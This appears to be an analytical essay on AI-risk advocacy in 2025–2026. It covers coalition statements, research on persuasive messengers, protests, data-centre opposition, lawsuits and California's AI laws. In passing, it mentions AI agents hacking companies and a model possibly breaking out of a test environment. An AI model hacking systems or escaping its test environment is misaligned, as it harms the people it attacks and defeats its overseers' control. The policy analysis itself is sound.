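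More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The published version includes demands for off-switches, labels on AI-generated content, safety tests for chatbots, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Its main text does not contain the words "extinction", "bias" or "discrimination".

Groups that fight discrimination gave up more than the other side of the old dispute, the groups that fear extinction. The principles don't mention extinction, but one of them would prohibit superintelligence on the same terms as the 2025 statement, so the second group kept its main demand. Groups that fight discrimination got principles on monopolies, privacy and corporate liability, but none against biased decisions in policing, housing or hiring. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute addressed some of these omissions in a separate statement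 that supported "the spirit" of the principles, added civil rights, collective bargaining and copyright, and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, gave Nguyen a practical reason for joining. Her union could press legislators on child safety by itself, but legislators would be more nervous if other unions, churches and some of the union's political opponents joined in. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

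The Future of Life Institute also polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles, asking them to choose between pairs of opposing statements (*New Poll*, 2026). Human control with strong oversight was the choice of 80 percent, while 10 percent chose fast, lightly regulated AI and 10 percent were unsure. Few people will pick the less attractive statement in such a pair, so the result is weak evidence of how the principles would fare against an opponent's best arguments. It also can't show whether the coalition's breadth persuaded anyone.

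### A common opponent

The November 2026 statement on Anthropic, published the day before the company's shares began trading, brought together people who would be unlikely to agree on any demand. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first", and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company" and reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

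Nate Soares of MIRI and the leaders of ControlAI and PauseAI signed. So did Émile Torres, a prominent critic of longtermism; the head of the Authors Guild; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the organiser, Dan Hendrycks, saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

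Careful wording can hold such a group together. The signatories say that Anthropic has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The Center for AI Safety complains that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills, while someone who dislikes regulation could sign the same phrase believing that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors. The signatories don't ask for any law, and their statement mentions neither extinction nor discrimination.

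This makes it a good way to damage a company's reputation but a poor basis for legislation. It may not have done Anthropic much damage, since the company's share sale raised a record $81 billion, though nobody knows how much the sale would have raised otherwise.

### Whether the speaker matters

Organisers recruit such different people partly because they expect each signatory to reach a different audience. Research on other subjects gives them some support. Adam Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017) found that a denial from a Republican politician was the most effective correction of the false rumour that Obama's health-care law would create "death panels". *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (Benegal and Scruggs, 2018) likewise found that Republicans who spoke up for the scientific consensus were the most persuasive. In both cases the speaker gained nothing politically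 by telling the truth.

Party loyalty can also matter more than an argument. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a harsh welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. Students tended to side with their own party even when the policy conflicted with their ideology. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), however, John Bullock found that when people received detailed information about a policy, its content affected their views at least as much as the party's position did.

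For AI, this suggests that a Republican voter may listen to Bannon on superintelligence but ignore Bengio. But Bannon's name could put off liberals, and few voters will read 900 names to find one they trust. Party cues may also become a problem for campaigners, because President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax". Researchers could measure these effects by showing people the 2025 statement with only conservative signatories, only liberal ones, both or none.

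Few studies have varied the messenger on AI itself. Brodeur and colleagues attributed their claims about AI's electricity use to either a scientist or a news article, and the source made little difference. Both sources are fairly neutral, however, and a pastor and a chief executive would probably differ more in their effect.

Unions may be good messengers on jobs. The Stand, a union news site, cites polling in which unions were the only institution with positive net trust, at +26. It also reports a newer survey in which people trusted unions more than employers or either political party to protect workers from AI. A union site has an interest in publicising such results, and they measure trust rather than persuasion. Clergy and bereaved parents are also prominent in the 2026 coalitions, but no comparable figures show how far they change minds about AI. Bogard can speak with authority about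 technology companies and children, but a sceptical listener might reply that her son's death involved social media, not a chatbot.

### When executives give the warning

A warning from someone who sells AI can seem unusually credible. In a 1966 experiment, *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had people read the opinions of a convicted criminal. He was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. A chief executive who calls the company's own product dangerous also appears to be arguing against self-interest.

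Whether an AI executive's warning looks like a sacrifice depends on what the listener thinks the executive will gain from it. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent tests of advanced models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, experts and former government evaluators say the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies also hoped to sell shares to the public, and investors may take a warning that a model is dangerously powerful mainly as evidence that it is powerful.

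In the companies' defense, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Anthropic had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Even so, people who already distrust AI executives can easily dismiss their warnings. In the Engagious focus groups, liberals found such warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

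Small requests can also make a large warning sound insincere. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Anthropic's chief executive for proposing to begin with transparency laws while predicting that powerful AI is a year or two away. Amodei argues that early rules could turn out to be "safety theater" and are hard to undo. That is a sensible argument about legislation, but it leaves listeners wondering why someone who sees such a danger is asking for so little.

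Employees who resign have less to gain from warning about AI, and someone who gives up a well-paid job over a fear probably means it. On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk then surged. Executives called for a slowdown in the same few days, so nobody can say how much of the surge was due to Coxon.

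### Radical allies

Campaigners also disagree about whether disruptive protesters help or harm the rest of their movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using two experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, described the same way each time, and about another faction of the same movement. When the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more.

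*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result for a real protest, using surveys of people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a motorway. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The radicals themselves may lose support, however, since *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements behind them.

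AI protests have mostly been milder. RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026) describes Guido Reichstadter, an activist who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices with a folding chair and a chalkboard. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a small crowd chanting against "a robot war" outside OpenAI. Neither account measures what the public thought of the protests. A hunger strike endangers only the striker, so people may not react to it as they do to a blocked motorway.

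In the experiments, radical tactics increased support for moderate groups, but a radical agenda did not. Some campaigners hope that MIRI's demand for a worldwide halt will make safety tests look moderate by comparison. MIRI makes that demand in books and briefings, which are not radical tactics, so the experiments give little reason to expect it to help moderate groups. The effect also requires people to tell the factions apart. Most voters know Friends of the Earth, but they may not know the difference between PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety, and could blame both for something that either one did.

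### What allies hold against each other

The oldest disagreement is over whether warnings of existential risk feed hype about AI. For the AI Now Institute, AI is fundamentally about the "concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", so talk of runaway machines can make the companies look more powerful than they are. In a related complaint, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that people were again discussing existential risk while neglecting present dangers, although military AI systems "are already used to kill people".

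Shevin, Born and Kirby (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, interviewed 40 funders, researchers and advocates in 2025 and found that this dispute is partly about facts. One interviewee said that people who expect AI to be a huge deal mostly work on existential risk, while those who work on fairness "mostly think AI isn't very good". Someone who doubts that AI works well has no reason to fear that it will take over. That doubt is harder to defend now, because AI has improved rapidly since the interviews. But a person can accept that AI is powerful and still think its owners are the real danger.

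Other interviewees saw less conflict. They said the damage can feel existential to communities that AI is already harming. They also mentioned "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could lose control by handing over one decision after another, without any machine rebelling. People worried about companies automating welfare decisions and people worried about superintelligence can both recognise that danger, and both want independent tests and corporate accountability. Demand Progress calls the tension between AI ethics and AI safety "counterproductive for both sides". Some interviewees nevertheless advised funders not to push groups into agreement, because they feared groupthink.

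The FrameWorks Institute wants advocates to share one message, but the message it recommends would be hard for a broad coalition to adopt. Its August 2026 toolkit for progressive movements, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026), repeats its advice to lead with justice and present AI as an issue of power.

| | FrameWorks toolkit | Pro-human declaration |
|---|---|---|
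| Main problem | AI repeats and amplifies existing injustice | Companies are replacing people and gathering power |
| Who suffers | Historically marginalised communities above all | Workers, children, families and faith communities |
| Values | Justice, equity, democracy | Dignity, liberty, family, self-government |
| Loss of control | Advises against presenting AI as an unstoppable force | Humans must stay in charge; no race to superintelligence |

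The toolkit's advice to blame unjust systems rather than individual bad actors also conflicts with the statement on Anthropic, which blames one company.

Conservatives in the alliance describe the problem differently. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". He seems unlikely to sign a text about equity. Feinberg and Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) found in experiments that arguments for liberal policies persuaded conservatives more when they drew on conservative values, such as patriotism and purity, than when they made the usual liberal case. The declaration's references to faith and family may therefore help persuade conservatives, but the research did not cover AI.

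Some progressives may hesitate to campaign alongside Trump supporters. Humans First, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, calls itself nonpartisan, but its director of conservative coalitions, Amy Kremer, co-founded Women for Trump. Spitfire News reports that Trump supporters are prominent on the group's social media, although its organisers kept party politics out of a public meeting in Manhattan. The meeting also drew an attack from the right. While it was under way, David Sacks, then a leading White House adviser on AI, called the group "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

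Once there is a bill to read, even groups that share a fear of catastrophe find it harder to avoid disagreeing over details. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praises the draft Great American AI Act, which would give the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, but reports that safety advocates could not agree on whether it went far enough. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted because it would override so much state law that passing nothing might be just as good.

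Child safety can divide allies too. In Florida, Kremer led a group to the state House speaker's office to demand a vote on a bill that would require a parent's permission for children to open accounts with chatbot companions. The bill's opponents include people who object to age-verification software and digital identity cards. The pro-human declaration promises both child protection and privacy. Its signatories could easily support both, but the two can conflict in practice because a company has to identify which users are children before it can keep them out.

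## From messages to action and law

The Seismic Foundation asked people which of its messages would make them most likely to act. By the end of 2026 there was also a record of what people had done about AI: what they had searched for, which groups they had joined, which building projects they had stopped and which laws their legislators had passed. This record covers action, which most of the experiments left out, but it is poor evidence of cause because nobody randomly assigned the public to hear different warnings.

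### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is over time, to compare three phrases worldwide from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but were low even then. They stayed very low after the pause letter and the British government's AI summit. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked three times, each after news of a death: in April 2023 (a man in Belgium), October 2024 (Sewell Setzer) and August 2025 (Adam Raine). Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose along with searches for "AI suicide" after the news about Raine.

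Google Trends sets the highest point on a graph to 100 and scales everything else to match, instead of showing the number of searches, so a line "close to zero" can still represent many searches. Suppose 200,000 people search for "AI suicide" in its busiest week and 1,000 search for "AI regulation" in an ordinary week. The line for "AI regulation" would sit at 0.5 and look flat, although 1,000 people a week were interested. Readers can therefore use the graphs to compare the phrases, but the graphs do not show that nobody cared about regulation before Raine's death became news.

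The timing of the searches also doesn't establish their cause. In the same month, the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply, and the AI industry was setting up groups to help elect opponents of regulation. Either of these, or the start of the school year, could have led people to look up "AI regulation". The earlier deaths are a bigger problem for the theory that news of a suicide makes people curious about regulation. On that theory, the Setzer story should have produced at least a small rise in October 2024, but searches stayed near zero. Perhaps the Raine story was much bigger. Searches also don't reveal opinions, since students, company lawyers and opponents of regulation might all look up the term.

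Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search patterns are volatile and may not predict lasting mobilisation, and they suggest that membership and donation figures would be better evidence. A year later, a striking membership figure came from a group that warns about extinction.

### Joining and marching

Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In September 2026, tens of thousands signed up to Pause AI UK within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic with a public warning, and another Anthropic researcher had put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) connects that figure with a protest at Downing Street that week. Joseph Miller, the director of Pause AI UK, credited Coxon, saying, "Suddenly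 the message clicks."

This is some evidence against the theory that most people cannot engage with warnings of extinction. Some people evidently engaged as parents. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who stopped abruptly in the street when she read the warnings on her phone after dropping her children off at school. But the warnings came at the same time as news of AI agents hacking companies, so nobody can tell how many people would have joined after hearing only one of them. Foot does not give a source for the number of sign-ups, and signing up takes much less effort than going to a protest.

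Far fewer people have turned up in person. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people attended the rally on 17 September, at the height of the publicity. In October, activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters as part of a nationwide protest for a freeze on AI development (KQED, *'Freeze AI Now'*, 2026). Around 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November, which the group called its largest so far, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Even if all 1,000 were new British supporters, they would be at most one in twenty of the people who signed up in September.

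Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds of people joined the March Against the Machines from the BBC's London headquarters to Downing Street. Its organisers, Pull The Plug and Extinction Rebellion, recruited mainly by warning about injustice and everyday harms. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists surveillance, misinformation, the theft of copyrighted work and damage to the environment, and says that AI is hurting especially women, racialised people and trans people. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026), an article in the left-wing newspaper Socialist Worker, also presents the march as a protest against the power of technology companies. But Mills reports that some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us".

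The extinction-led rally was probably the larger of the two, but that is weak evidence about which message works better, because PauseAI had just gained a long list of new supporters to invite and the two groups appeal to different people. Both crowds were also small compared with the share of the public that tells pollsters it is worried. The EA Forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that only a little over 1,000 people have committed to a march on Washington named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, fewer than already work on or study AI safety.

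### Lawmakers and planning boards

Groups that lead with extinction warnings have had more success in private meetings, where ControlAI persuaded 112 British lawmakers to back its campaign. But backing a campaign commits a lawmaker to much less than voting for a bill, and the British government has been cautious. Foot quotes Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, telling a trade union congress in September that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" and were ready to work with other countries. She did not endorse the pause that PauseAI wants. A member of the European Parliament gave one reason for such caution, telling PauseAI that she agreed with the group but could not act without public support.

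Opponents of data centres have won more tangible results. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that by July local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* reports that politicians in New York and many local communities had also adopted moratoriums, pauses or audits.

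A warning about data centres may be easier to act on than one about extinction without necessarily being more persuasive. A data centre needs land, electricity and usually a permit. Residents know which officials to complain to and can see whether they have won, so a local campaign offers what Gamson calls agency. People who fear superintelligence have no equivalent of a planning board to appeal to.

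The victories may also be smaller than they look. A delayed project can still go ahead, and a company that loses in one county can build in another. Brookings calls the land-use fights a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life, but some opponents may care only about noise or electricity bills. Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about how to treat the opponents of data centres. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* advises against correcting people's mistakes about data centres in a condescending way, because the loss of goodwill outweighs the benefit of the correction.

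### Lawsuits over children

Families of teenagers who died sued AI companies. Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, which made the chatbot he used, in October 2024, and Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. State attorneys general also wrote to AI companies about the danger to children. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

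California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, less than two months after the Raine lawsuit. Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill in January, before Raine died, so Raine's death cannot have prompted it, though it may have made the bill harder to oppose. State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, so a few would be expected to pass even without a public outcry.

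### AI in the 2026 midterms

Candidates campaigned on data centres before they campaigned on chatbots or the risk of extinction. Fortune (2025) saw signs of a backlash against AI in the elections of November 2025, when many voters objected to the spread of data centres and their demand for electricity. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia that month after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for power. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* credits her victory to that message, but this overstates its role, since she also benefited from the other factors that helped Democrats that year. Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, later campaigned on making data centres pay more tax.

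Weigel's *The year tech started losing* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the backlash had turned politicians of both parties into AI sceptics, who warned that the industry would rob communities of their autonomy. This warning is closer to an injustice message than to a complaint about bills, because it accuses the industry of taking away a right. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) had recommended something similar in March, arguing that the 2025 debate about humans and machines had little political pull and that a contest between populists and defenders of institutions better describes American politics.

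According to Brookings, technology leaders put tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, while groups led by technology workers who wanted stronger oversight had far smaller budgets. One industry super PAC, Leading the Future, targeted Alex Bores, the sponsor of a New York AI safety law, early on. A group linked to it ran advertisements about his former job at Palantir, a company whose software immigration officers use. The advertisements may have focused on his job because the industry doubted that its view of AI would win votes.

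The November results alone cannot show which warnings worked. A winning candidate who campaigned against data centres also had a party, an opponent and a position on the cost of living, which voters ranked well above AI just before the election. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar districts with and without a proposed data centre. They could also randomly choose which households receive advertisements about AI and then ask people how they voted.

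Before the vote, Brookings predicted that other politicians would embrace moratoriums if several prominent supporters of data centres lost to opponents. Legislators could do so even if AI decided none of the races, because they act on what they believe voters care about.

### The theory of spillover

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigns about everyday harms, such as those involving electricity bills or chatbots for teenagers, can also reduce catastrophic risks like human extinction through spillover. Their theory has four steps.

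1. Several harms anger several groups. Parents worry about chatbots, workers about layoffs and residents about data centres.
2. The complaints add up. Legislators who hear from all these groups conclude that voters want something done about AI in general.
3. Legislators pass broad measures. Trippenbach and colleagues list safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers.
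4. The same measures help against catastrophe. A government office that can inspect a model for danger to children could later inspect it for danger to everyone.

Environmental policy developed in a similar way. Air quality, wildlife and energy security were once separate subjects that gradually came together as "the environment". Trippenbach and colleagues present this as a way of thinking about AI, not a prediction.

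*Governing Artificial Intelligence* gives some evidence that people want similar protection from different dangers. In December 2025 its researchers asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose from pairs of hypothetical rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first, and the preference was about equally strong in all three areas. A voter who wants a law because of one harm may therefore be happy for it to cover others.

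But the same study suggests that the third step is difficult. Of the approaches it compares, the American government's was the furthest from what the public, including the American public, wanted. People with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs also put less emphasis on safety than everyone else, and legislators tend to come from that group. If politicians can satisfy public demand with a narrow law, they may not pass a broad one.

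The fourth step depends on how a law is written. Checking whether a chatbot encourages self-harm reveals little about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or would break out of a test environment. A law that requires only the first kind of test does almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk. If a law gives inspectors access to the model and lets them decide what to test, they can add tests for new dangers as they appear.

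### Two California laws

Two California laws provide a test of the theory. In the autumn of 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and two weeks later SB 243, on companion chatbots. The table shows which of the measures that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for were in each law when he signed it.

| Measure | SB 243 (companion chatbots) | SB 53 (catastrophic risk) |
|---|---|---|
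| Safety testing before release | No | Partly: large developers must publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risk and follow them |
| Independent audits | No | No, though developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
| Liability | Yes: injured users can sue for damages | Partly: the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Transparency | Yes: chatbots must identify themselves as AI where users could be misled, and operators must publish their suicide-prevention procedures | Yes: developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state |
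| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes |

SB 243 has two of the five measures, and both cover only companion chatbots. Its other main provisions restrict sexual content and require chatbots to remind children to take breaks and tell them they are talking to a machine. Nobody could use it to inspect an agent that hacks other companies. A court case under SB 243 might still help indirectly by getting judges and companies used to the idea that an AI developer can be responsible for what its product does. This spillover would be much weaker than that from an inspectorate with general powers.

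Trippenbach and colleagues foresaw this outcome, warning that campaigns may stall at "shallow interventions", such as age limits on chatbots or symbolic bans. Parental controls and content warnings, they argue, could calm the public without giving governments any new capacity. Character.AI's restriction on teenagers is one such age limit, which the company adopted before any law required it. They also warn that the industry might fight back by calling the whole subject a moral panic. To avoid stalling, they want campaigners to use each victory to argue for broader rules instead of moving on.

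SB 53 covers catastrophic risk by design, not because of spillover. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it for that purpose after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, sponsored by Bores. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety plans, and it gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents. Both laws passed while AI ranked low among the public's priorities, which counts against the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that mobilising people around everyday harms is "necessary" for action on AI.

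It could still be true that frightened experts can obtain a transparency law by themselves but need public anger for anything that costs companies a lot of money, which is a weaker version of their claim. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down in an emergency, and SB 53 requires neither. Without much pressure from voters, legislators may be able to pass only what a powerful industry will tolerate.

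Another bill shows how campaigners could link the two concerns deliberately instead of waiting for spillover. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a moratorium on data centres, an idea with strong local support. A comment under the LessWrong post *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* quotes a clause from his summary that would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws to protect workers, the environment and humanity from "existential risks". But the bill is only a proposal, and legislators can easily drop such clauses when they negotiate.

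### Leicht's case against a movement

Some people who want AI to be safe think campaigners should not try to build a popular movement. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would probably do more harm than good. He made the argument shortly before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published in 2025.

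Leicht argues that most supporters of regulation are not motivated by complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers would have to recruit them by appealing to concerns about jobs, the environment or inequality, or to dislike of technology companies. Those subjects are easier to campaign on and would gradually take over the movement. Politicians could then satisfy its members with laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk. This is the same stalling problem, which Leicht thinks is the likely result and Trippenbach and colleagues think good organisers can avoid.

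He also believes that AI safety is a poor subject for a mass campaign. Movements need a simple demand that stays the same for years, as leaving the European Union did for British Eurosceptics, but the best policies on AI change with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would by now have an unworkable demand. Members also cannot tell whether they are succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can watch deaths fall as they move from seat belts to speed limits.

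His third objection is that organising could spoil existing public support. Leicht argues that 99 senators voted to remove the ban on state AI laws in July 2025 because the opposition to it looked genuine. Politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what millions of others may think, rather than as voters, and the sign is worthless if a wealthy funder paid to produce it. Embarrassing protesters could also damage the reputation of experts who work quietly with governments. Leicht accepts that radical groups sometimes help moderate ones, but only when people can tell them apart, which is hard if both have the same funders.

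Leicht would prefer a range of narrow organisations that represent real constituencies, such as unions on work or artists on copyright. He points to Encode as a model, a youth organisation that has campaigned against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. His approach has a lot in common with the Seismic Foundation's advice to talk about everyday harms, but he wants people who already care about a harm to speak for themselves, while the foundation wants to use such concerns to build pressure for broader rules.

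### Replies to Leicht

Trippenbach and colleagues agree with him that a movement focused only on AI safety would be a mistake, but they argue that some popular movement is still needed because politicians will otherwise give in to the industry. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, goes further and says a broader base may be the field's only way to get what it wants.

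*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues against moderate advocacy. SB 1047 was the kind of moderate bill that experts recommend, yet companies fought it until it was vetoed, and the post doubts that they would accept any bill. It compares moderate advocates to Neville Chamberlain, who tried to appease Hitler. This argument overlooks SB 53, a weaker bill that became law a year after the veto, so moderation has achieved a little.

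The post has a better answer to the charge that movements are artificial, which is for people in AI safety to work with existing organisations. Its example is the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, which includes two unions with about 1,000 members each. A union that joins for its own reasons is hard to dismiss as a front. The post also argues that clumsy activism rarely does harm unless it is violent or destructive, but offers no evidence for this.

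Others reply that successful movements often change their demands. Many Brexit campaigners later regrouped around immigration and blamed elites for betraying them. A movement against AI could do the same, although Leicht might answer that this rarely leads to careful laws. Some critics argue on principle that ordinary people have a right to campaign about a danger to their own children. Leicht responds that he objects only to strategists manufacturing such a campaign.

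The events of September 2026 provided evidence for both sides. The sign-ups to Pause AI UK followed a resignation and some frightening news, so they look much more like spontaneous concern than the result of a funder's plan. The group's demand that companies not develop the next generation of AI is also simple and does not depend on a technical threshold. Leicht had doubted that warnings about loss of control could attract a mass following without help from other grievances.

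But the accusation Leicht predicted came within days. Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on a conservative American blog, dismissed protests in San Francisco, Poland and outside an OpenAI office near Seattle as a staged panic. Opponents would probably have said this whoever organised the protests, so it matters mainly if legislators believe it. Leicht has since turned to a danger that could arise without any organisers. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he discusses how even a small rise in unemployment caused by AI could upend national politics, particularly if companies stop hiring young office workers.
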